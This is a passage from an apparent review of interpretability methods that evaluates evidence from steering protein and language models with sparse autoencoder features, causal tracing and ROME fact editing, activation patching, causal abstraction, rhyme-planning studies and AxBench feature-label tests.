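Helix appears to be the clearest success, and Hinjos and Urcelay regard it as the only one. But the correction alone raised the helix share from 54 to 77 percent, and clamping a feature then added almost nothing. The correction moves activations towards typical values, which may tend to produce helices.

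Some of the rise from 54 to 73 percent without the correction could come from how the researchers selected sequences. When they clamped a feature, they generated each sequence 100 times and kept the version in which the feature was most active, but when they clamped nothing, they kept the last version. Any rise due to this selection would support the claim that the feature is active on helices, but not the claim that it produces them. The missing control is to keep the most active of 100 versions without clamping.

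The zinc finger feature was the best of the four at detecting its structure in natural proteins, but steering with it never produced a complete zinc finger. A zinc finger of this type folds around a zinc atom held by two cysteines and two histidines. Steering added histidines, which improved the partial matches, but did not put the amino acids in the right arrangement. As with Arad and colleagues' features for "primary" and "hair", what activated the feature was a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

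*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Villegas Garcia and Ansuini, 2025) had reported steering the same small model towards zinc fingers. With the correction and a clamp of 3, Hinjos and Urcelay's success rate depended on the criterion. It was 99 percent if any partial match counts, and zero if the whole motif has to be present.

### Errors that grow with the steering

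The coiled coil result depends on the program used to detect coiled coils, in which two or more helices wind around each other. The program reads only the sequence, and Hinjos and Urcelay concluded that it had misclassified long single helices as coiled coils.

The share of sequences that such a program accepts is

h = ps + (1 − p)f

where p is the true share of coiled coils, s is the share of these that the program recognises, and f is the share of other sequences that it wrongly accepts. Without steering, the program accepted none of the 100 sequences, so f seemed to be close to zero. If f had stayed there, 33 percent acceptance would have meant that at least about a third of the steered sequences were coiled coils. If Hinjos and Urcelay are right, p was zero throughout and f rose from 0 to 33 percent, because steering produced exactly the kind of sequence that confuses the program. Testing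 an instrument on unsteered outputs does not show how often it will be wrong about steered ones.

Their conclusion is not certain, though, because some natural coiled coils form when two copies of a single short helix pair up. A structure prediction for one chain would not show that, but a laboratory could make the sequences and test whether they pair.

The helix and strand measurements have a different weakness, which is that they rely on predicted structures. ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, produced the structures, and a second program labelled the helices and strands. ESMFold's confidence in the helix structures averaged only 50 to 64 out of 100. ESMFold also builds on a larger version of ESM-2, so it may share some of the small model's mistakes.

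In a separate experiment, Hinjos and Urcelay steered natural proteins towards properties such as repelling water. ESMFold predicted that the altered proteins would fold badly. They also ran the same procedure with the steering strength set to zero. For one group of stable proteins, the average confidence in the overall fold still fell from 0.65 to 0.29, because the procedure replaced so many amino acids. Without this control, they would probably have blamed the steering for the poor folding.

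The correction did not last either. It brought steered activations close to natural ones, but when the researchers fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the activations were no more natural than without the correction. The model had turned the corrected activations into amino acids, which then produced new, uncorrected activations.

### Sequences that please a predictor

In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a larger ESM-2 towards soluble proteins. They used the average difference between activations for more and less soluble proteins, not a sparse autoencoder feature. Under strong steering, one output was a chain made entirely of glycine, the simplest amino acid. A solubility predictor scored it 0.99, while ESMFold's confidence, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.35.

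People can't judge solubility by reading a protein sequence, but they can see that it repeats one letter. Looking at the output would have exposed this failure faster than the predictor did. Looking would help less with a sequence that used all 20 amino acids and still couldn't fold.

The steered activations had moved towards the average for natural proteins, until they resembled those for random amino acids. Zhang and colleagues measured this at each position by taking the distance of each of the 1,280 activations from its natural average, in standard deviations, then squaring these distances and adding them up. The score averaged 1,226 without steering, 642 with the strongest steering in one experiment, and 604 for random sequences. An intervention can therefore leave the natural range by making activations too close to average, which a check for extreme values would miss.

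They used the score to discard bad sequences after generation, keeping only those that scored above 1,229. In one test, only 16 percent passed, and their average ESMFold confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the full set. Predicted solubility also rose, from 0.40 to 0.49. The filter makes the remaining sequences more believable, but researchers also need to report the 84 percent that failed, or the steering will look far more dependable than it is.

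ESMFold is less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape. In *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) built a language model for protein regions of this kind. For each of eight functions or locations in the cell, they chose the 30 features most associated with it and steered along all 30 directions at once. When they fed the generated sequences back into the model, only 24 percent of the intended features were active on average. Researchers should therefore check that a feature they amplified is active in the finished sequence before asking what it does to the protein.

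When Liu and colleagues instead retrained the model to produce sequences that activate the features, the figure rose to 90 percent, while natural sequences with the same functions activated only 21 percent. For the nuclear pore complex, the gateway to the cell's nucleus, a predictor of location gave the new sequences an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.42 for natural sequences from the complex. The new sequences seem unlikely to belong there twice as surely as the natural ones, so they may just contain an unusual concentration of whatever the predictor responds to.

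One of their controls addresses part of this problem. They shuffled the amino acids in the new sequences, which changes the order but keeps the same number of each amino acid. For most locations, including the nuclear pore complex, the predicted scores depended largely on the order. For stress granules and P-bodies, they depended partly on the amino acid composition alone. The control shows which features the predictor responds to, but not whether a cell would respond to them too.

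### Annotations and laboratory measurements

Researchers can test a claim about what a feature in a protein or genome model means without generating anything, by comparing the feature's activity with existing annotations. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a feature associated with prophages, which are viral sequences inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on more genomes. In some, the feature marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. The prophage label is roughly right, but this test doesn't measure how amplifying the feature would change the DNA that Evo 2 generates.

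Most of the evidence for use claims about generated proteins still comes from predictors. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* describes clamping and ablating features in a model that generates enzymes, and reports an improvement in predicted activity.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025), researchers amplified features that predicted a protein's fitness, a measure of how well it performs in a laboratory test, and had ESM-2 design new variants. For most proteins, a trained network then estimated the variants' fitness. The researchers had a better check for one protein, SPG1, because a laboratory had already measured the possible variants at four positions, of which there are 20⁴, or 160,000. They limited the designs to those positions and looked up each design's measured fitness.

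A mistake in ESM-2 or in a predictor cannot make a poor SPG1 variant score well in this test. The researchers also compared the designs with random mutations, which helps show whether the steering did better than chance. But fitness is a single number, so the laboratory result has much the same limitation as a classifier's accuracy. If a researcher amplified a feature named "binding site" and fitness rose, the feature might have improved binding or made the protein more stable. To test whether the name is accurate, she would need separate laboratory measurements of binding and stability.

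## Facts located and edited in language models

Simple factual answers are easy to check, such as "Seattle" when the question is where the Space Needle is. Many researchers have therefore studied language models by asking for a fact, changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. At first, the changed answers seemed to show where a model stores its facts. Later experiments have undermined that conclusion, although the edits still work.

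### Blurring a name and restoring one state

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token of the prompt. As in FLUX, each layer adds the outputs of an attention sublayer and an MLP to each token's hidden state.

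For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. The researchers run the model normally and record every hidden state. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can hardly tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
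3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one hidden state from the normal run, then let the later layers continue as usual. If the probability rose to 0.4, say, that state would have recovered 43 percent of what the noise removed.

They repeated the third run for every token and layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, the one at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At that token, restoring the MLPs' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

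This supports a use claim about those states, but a restored state might only identify the building for the later layers, which then supply "Seattle". Meng and colleagues partly tested this by restoring an early state while keeping the later MLP outputs for that token at their noisy values. The early state then lost its effect, so the effect depends on those MLPs. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

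### Writing "Paris" into one layer

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix of weights in one MLP. The first half of the MLP turns the hidden state into a vector k, the key, and the matrix W then turns the key into an output v = Wk, the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they

- average the keys at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random introductions, which gives k\*,
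- search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a", and
- change W so that k\* produces v\*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C records which keys commonly occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For other keys, the change depends on how similar they are to k\*. In a made-up case with two-number keys, C equal to the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) gives the same output as before, while (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 percent of the change.

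On 7,500 invented facts, ROME almost always made the new answer more probable than the old one. It did the same for 96.4 percent of rephrased questions. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the invented one in 75.4 percent of cases after editing, down from 78.1 percent before. Ordinary retraining of one layer also succeeded on the original questions, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent.

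ROME had therefore changed more than the model's reply to one sentence. Its edits carried over to rephrased questions best when made at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

However, they had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

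### What tracing predicted about editing

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already answered correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of restoring the MLPs in five adjacent layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and computed

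rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing finds the place to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite there.

The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

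Those percentages need careful interpretation because edits at most layers nearly always succeeded, which left little for tracing to predict. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rephrased questions and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods whose success was less uniform.

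They also tried other edits, including erasing and strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a blurred subject, which is almost the same setup as tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one place can outweigh information from another. Suppose, for illustration, that layers 16 to 20 add 6 points to the score for "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 10 points to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 16 to 20 still add their points to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input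 from earlier ones.

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. If we treat the average rewrite scores as rough chances of success, an edit at layer 6 has a 99 percent chance of working if the fact is there. If the fact is in another layer, the chance is probably still at least 96 percent, because edits work almost everywhere. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03. A successful edit can't confirm that the fact was in layer 6, just as pruned image generators' failure to produce copies couldn't confirm that the images were gone.

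Tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that it is useless. It may also accurately show where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

Researchers nevertheless still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six adjacent layers in each model, and describes a result as evidence of "highly localized factual storage". Other recent results give reasons for doubt:

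- In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in hidden words. Tracing closely matched the best layers to edit in one model, LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but not in another, Dream (0.33). Three ways of locating facts agreed with one another in Dream, so a faulty tracing method is not a likely explanation.
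- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers chosen by tracing did slightly better than the last three layers on four of five measures. Since the last layer was also the worst choice in GPT-J, this is a low bar.

### A direction that changes the answer by another route

Instead of changing weights, a researcher can copy activations from one run into another, which is called activation patching. For instance, she can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and put some of its activations from "The Colosseum is in" into that run. If the model answers "Rome", those activations seem to carry the location. To be more precise about which part matters, she can copy only the component along one direction v, a vector of length 1:

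h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Here h is the activation in the run she changes and h′ is the one from the other run.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the network just returns x. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 would affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Unit 3 does the work. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5:

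| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. The difference in unit 1 switches on unit 2, which adds 4 to the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries x, just as unit 3 does, but the network never uses that route. This is a simple case of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues later described.

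Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and which breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model answers "Mary". Earlier work had found that it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the answer in the intended way. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". At 100 percent, the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers "John":

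| Place | Everything there | The trained direction | The direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, replacing all the activations slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", but replacing only one direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the MLP's output. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's trained weights with random ones, so the effect can't be good evidence of what the MLP had learned. In the hidden state, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and the researchers consider that direction genuine.

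They found the same problem with facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP could change the answer about the Eiffel Tower to "Rome", but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a change along one direction has nearly the same effect as a ROME edit, but almost never works without its disconnected part. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, because an edit can open a dormant route through an MLP whether or not the fact was there. Such an edit can still alter the model as intended, but it doesn't show where the original fact was.

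### The reply and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. Unit 3 in the small network has one. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that test, unit 3 would count as an illusion even though it is obviously the correct direction.

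This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because the network has only one output number and both remainders point the same way. The small network therefore can't be used to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues also note that their labels for the network's units are somewhat artificial, since rotating the units can make the misleading direction look like the natural one.

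Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three effects of that size would be enough to change it. The objection to the experiment with facts is harder to answer, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may therefore have found only a way to produce the other answer. The experiment with names, however, used new names and sentences for testing.

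Both sides agree that DAS can find such directions but disagree about what the directions mean. The MLP might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, or it might contain no signal that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues think the second is more likely, partly because such directions appear even with random weights. The changed answer doesn't show which explanation is right, because the answer would change under either one.

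### Mappings that can fit almost anything

The dispute is about a single direction, but DAS is part of a broader approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and give the other one", and a mapping from each step to something in the network. She then changes a step in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

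Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always reach 100 percent if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, a hidden state that produces it. The hidden state then identifies the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and move the network into a state that gives that answer, without the network having to carry out the algorithm itself.

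The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible mapping to match an algorithm for the name task to language models with random weights, and got 100 percent accuracy. A researcher who tested only the trained model would have considered that score an excellent result. The mapping failed on names that were not used to train it, so testing on new examples was an effective check here.

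Linear mappings, such as the rotations that DAS normally uses, looked safer because their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, so researchers seemed to lose little by using only linear mappings.

But linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one. The mapping had linked a direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" to one that changes "is" to "are".

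They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed algorithm carries a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the model answers 91. If the researchers patch in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should become 81. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation made such changes reliably. But removing the two dimensions it had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. That drop is a little larger than the one from removing random dimensions, and other parts of the model may have compensated, but addition doesn't depend much on those two dimensions.

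These cases change the dispute about illusions because neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The model normally uses the direction for "is" and "are", for example. *Parasite Features* treats the earlier illusions as a special case and argues that the combination is false because the model processes the two directions independently. Independence is easy to accept for gender and verbs but harder to establish for carrying, since a carry should change the tens digit.

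### When a part does more than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' successful case, the trained direction reduced the preference for "Mary" by 140.7 percent, but replacing the entire hidden state reduced it by only 123.6 percent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the larger effect does not necessarily mean DAS isolated the right information, although many researchers would see it as a sign that it had.

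They prove that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. This happens in the small network, where the rule is exact. Replacing all three units changes the output from 1 to 5, an effect of 4. Patching along the direction that weights all three units equally adds 8/3 to each and changes the output to 9, an effect of 8, so the rest of the state has an effect of −4. This direction has twice the effect of the whole state, although it mixes the unit that produces the effect of 4 with one that is disconnected and one that is dormant.

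DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which rewards this kind of excess. For a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained direction changed the score for the answer three times as much as switching to the other review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared, which shows that it had come largely from the training objective rather than the network.

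Patching the whole state is a useful control because it involves no training. But if patching a whole MLP has no effect, the MLP may still contain two signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues and their critics could not settle whether this was the case.

### A word compared with a label

A one-word answer is the same kind of evidence as a classifier's label, but the model picks it from a much longer list than the scene classifier's 365 labels. This helps to rule out general damage as the cause of a changed answer. A damaged model might stop saying "Seattle", but it would rarely say "Paris" instead, and even more rarely give 81 as the sum of 27 and 64.

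That advantage largely disappears when a researcher trains the intervention to produce the word. ROME searches for a value that makes the model say "Paris", so we should expect the model to say "Paris" afterwards. The same is true of a classifier. An adversarial attack can make it label a photo of a ski resort as a bedroom, but this doesn't show where the classifier stores the concept of a bedroom.

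The output word can also stay the same when the scores change. In the MLP experiment, the average preference for "Mary" was about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7 percent on the logarithmic scale leaves it at roughly 6 to 1, so the model still outputs "Mary". But the scores can exaggerate a change. Wu and colleagues point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the same measure gives a reduction of about 50 percent, although the probability has barely changed.

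Asking a language model more questions gives better evidence, just as testing a classifier on more photographs does. A researcher can rephrase a question to check whether an edit changed a fact or only the reply to one sentence, and ask about nearby landmarks to check whether the edit changed other facts too. To test a claim about where a fact is stored, however, she has to disable the layer that supposedly holds it, without writing in a new fact. If the model still outputs "Seattle" for every wording of the question, that layer is not the only place that can supply the answer. If it no longer does, she still has to disable other layers one at a time, since several may be equally necessary.

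## Steering language models and reading the text

A sentence can match or contradict a prediction in more ways than a single word can, so free text might give language models some of image generators' advantage. Rhyming poems provide the clearest test so far, because the last word of a line is easy to check and the earlier words have to lead up to it.

### A rhyme word chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could write the line without regard to the ending and look for a rhyme at the last word, or it could select "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The researchers call the second method planning, and had expected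 to find the first.

They trained a transcoder with 30 million features and built attribution graphs like those Mazur and colleagues later built for FLUX. In the graph for the word "rabbit", important features were active on the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then raised that word's score at the end of the line.

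The graph describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the claim on the model itself. They named the features before measuring the effects of changing them. In one test, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In another test, they suppressed the "rabbit" features, and in the middle of the line the model no longer favoured "like", which begins a comparison with a rabbit, and produced words that suited "habit" instead.

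They also let the model rewrite the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". Adding the "green" feature at the line break made it write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and adding the "rabbit" feature made it write "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added feature's word in 70 percent of cases.

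### What the rest of the line adds

If the researchers had measured only the probability of "green", the result would have been ambiguous. The feature might push the model towards "green" only at the last word, producing something like "Illuminating the peaceful green". A plan and a late push both predict the new ending, so the ending alone gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the late push doesn't predict the meadow.

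However, a feature for greenery in general would also predict a meadow. Lindsey and colleagues count a line ending "like a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit", so that feature may represent something broader than the word. A topic doesn't explain why the word so often comes last, but a line about a rabbit might end with "rabbit" fairly often anyway. The researchers could test this by adding a feature that is active on text about rabbits but not at line breaks in poems, then recording where in the line the word appears.

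In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by steering towards a sound. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token in a new poem. Lines that rhyme have little else in common, so this difference is unlikely to represent a topic. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

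They also had a good test of whether steering acted only at the end of the line. They removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line to rhyme with, the model should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the rest of the line already leads to one. Regenerated words matched the original rhyme more often than chance in all 23 models. Steered lines led to their new rhymes about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs.

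That doesn't settle how early the model chooses a rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the last word's activations may make the model treat "brick" as if it sounded like "pain". The model could then use that word to choose a rhyme halfway through the second line, which would be enough to pass the regeneration test. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect in four examples, and they mattered mostly near the end of the second line.

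Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen 3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead. Their clearest examples of planning span much less text, as when a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" just before that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that whether planning information forms at a particular place in a model depends on the model's size and design.

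Inserting a word also shows only that a model can write a line that leads to it, not that it usually chooses one in advance. For the carrot poem, the suppression tests support the stronger claim. The evidence is weaker for other poems, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed the features. They got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

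### A large test of feature names

For most features, the predicted effect is much vaguer than a rhyme. A feature might have the label "references to political events", and someone has to decide whether the steered text fits it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 such labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have named features based on the text that activates them.

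For each label, the researchers steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then acted as judge and gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They combined these with the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a reply full of the right words gets no credit if it is otherwise useless. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and measured its score on the other five.

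A separate test measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. Its score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
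| Autoencoder feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for detection only | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting here means asking a language model whether the concept is present or telling it to include the concept. It was easily the best way to steer, but this matters more for controlling a model than for understanding it, because seeing a model mention baseball when told to doesn't show us which of its features represent baseball.

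The last two rows are more relevant to interpretation. The direction trained for detection recognised concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it.

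A low steering score doesn't refute a claim about what a feature means. The feature may detect the concept well, but the network may use it for something other than writing about that concept. Or the feature may have a bad label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels by matching features to the tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, the features they selected steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site, so the result shows that some features have accurate names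 and the expected effects, but not that a typical feature does.

### One feature, two descriptions

In a sparse autoencoder, separate weights determine when a feature activates and what effect it has. The two sets of weights need not correspond to the same concept, so a description based on one can be wrong about the other.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of description for about 12,000 features and neurons. One summarised the text that activated a feature most. The other summarised the feature's effects on the model's output, using either the tokens its direction points towards or the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature.

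To test a description against the feature's inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test it against the outputs, they gave a judge model three sets of text, one written with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

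Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on a feature's effects did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge picked the right set 49 percent of the time with descriptions based on activating text, and 55 and 57 percent of the time with the two kinds based on effects. Combining both kinds of evidence worked better than using either alone on both tests.

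These are modest scores for a fairly easy task. If a feature makes a model write about dogs, a judge given the description "animals" would probably still pick the right set, since two random features are unlikely to produce text about animals. The test can reject a description that is completely wrong, but not one that is too broad. GPT-4o mini also judged the descriptions after writing most of them itself, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

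The researchers then compared the descriptions of 100 features by hand. The description based on activating text was similar to the one based on effects for 41 features and had no clear relation to it for 13. For the rest, one description was more general than the other, or the two described different aspects of the feature. All the descriptions in this sample had passed both tests, so serious disagreements are probably more common among features in general.

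In one of their examples, a feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Anyone who knew only one of these facts would misname the feature. Together, they suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An unrelated prompt has no business setting, so amplifying the feature there makes the model write about war itself.

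Arad and colleagues chose features for steering by their effects instead of by the text that activates them. They ran AxBench on the larger Gemma 2 model and kept only features with high output scores, meaning that amplifying them makes the tokens associated with them more probable. With these features, the average steering scores at two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench study.

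They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved them only by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. They suggest the rest of the improvement may come from different instructions or from instability in the judge. The filter also removes the concepts that are hardest to steer towards, while the other methods in AxBench were tested on all of them.

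Even a feature with high input and output scores can have an unexpected effect. One feature that is active on the word "contact" and also points towards it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The model continued as if "contact" were already there, as it did with the "primary" feature that produced "school".

### Steering text that a model fills in

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, steered Dream and LLaDA, which write by filling in blanks over many steps. The researchers added a feature's direction at each of 30 steps and scored the result with

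S = concept gain + 0.3 × relative fall in perplexity

At the deepest layer tested in Dream, the concept gain was 0.33 and perplexity fell by 18 percent, for a score of 0.38. At the same layer in Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model of similar size, the gain was 0.03 and perplexity rose by 19 percent, for a score of −0.02. The difference between the models was much smaller at the other layers, and Qwen did slightly better at one middle layer.

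Dream may have responded more strongly partly because it received more steering. The researchers tried the same range of strengths on both models, but they steered every position in Dream's text again at each step. They also used only five short openings and 30 tokens for each feature. The fall in perplexity is not clearly an improvement, since text that keeps repeating a phrase is also easy to predict.

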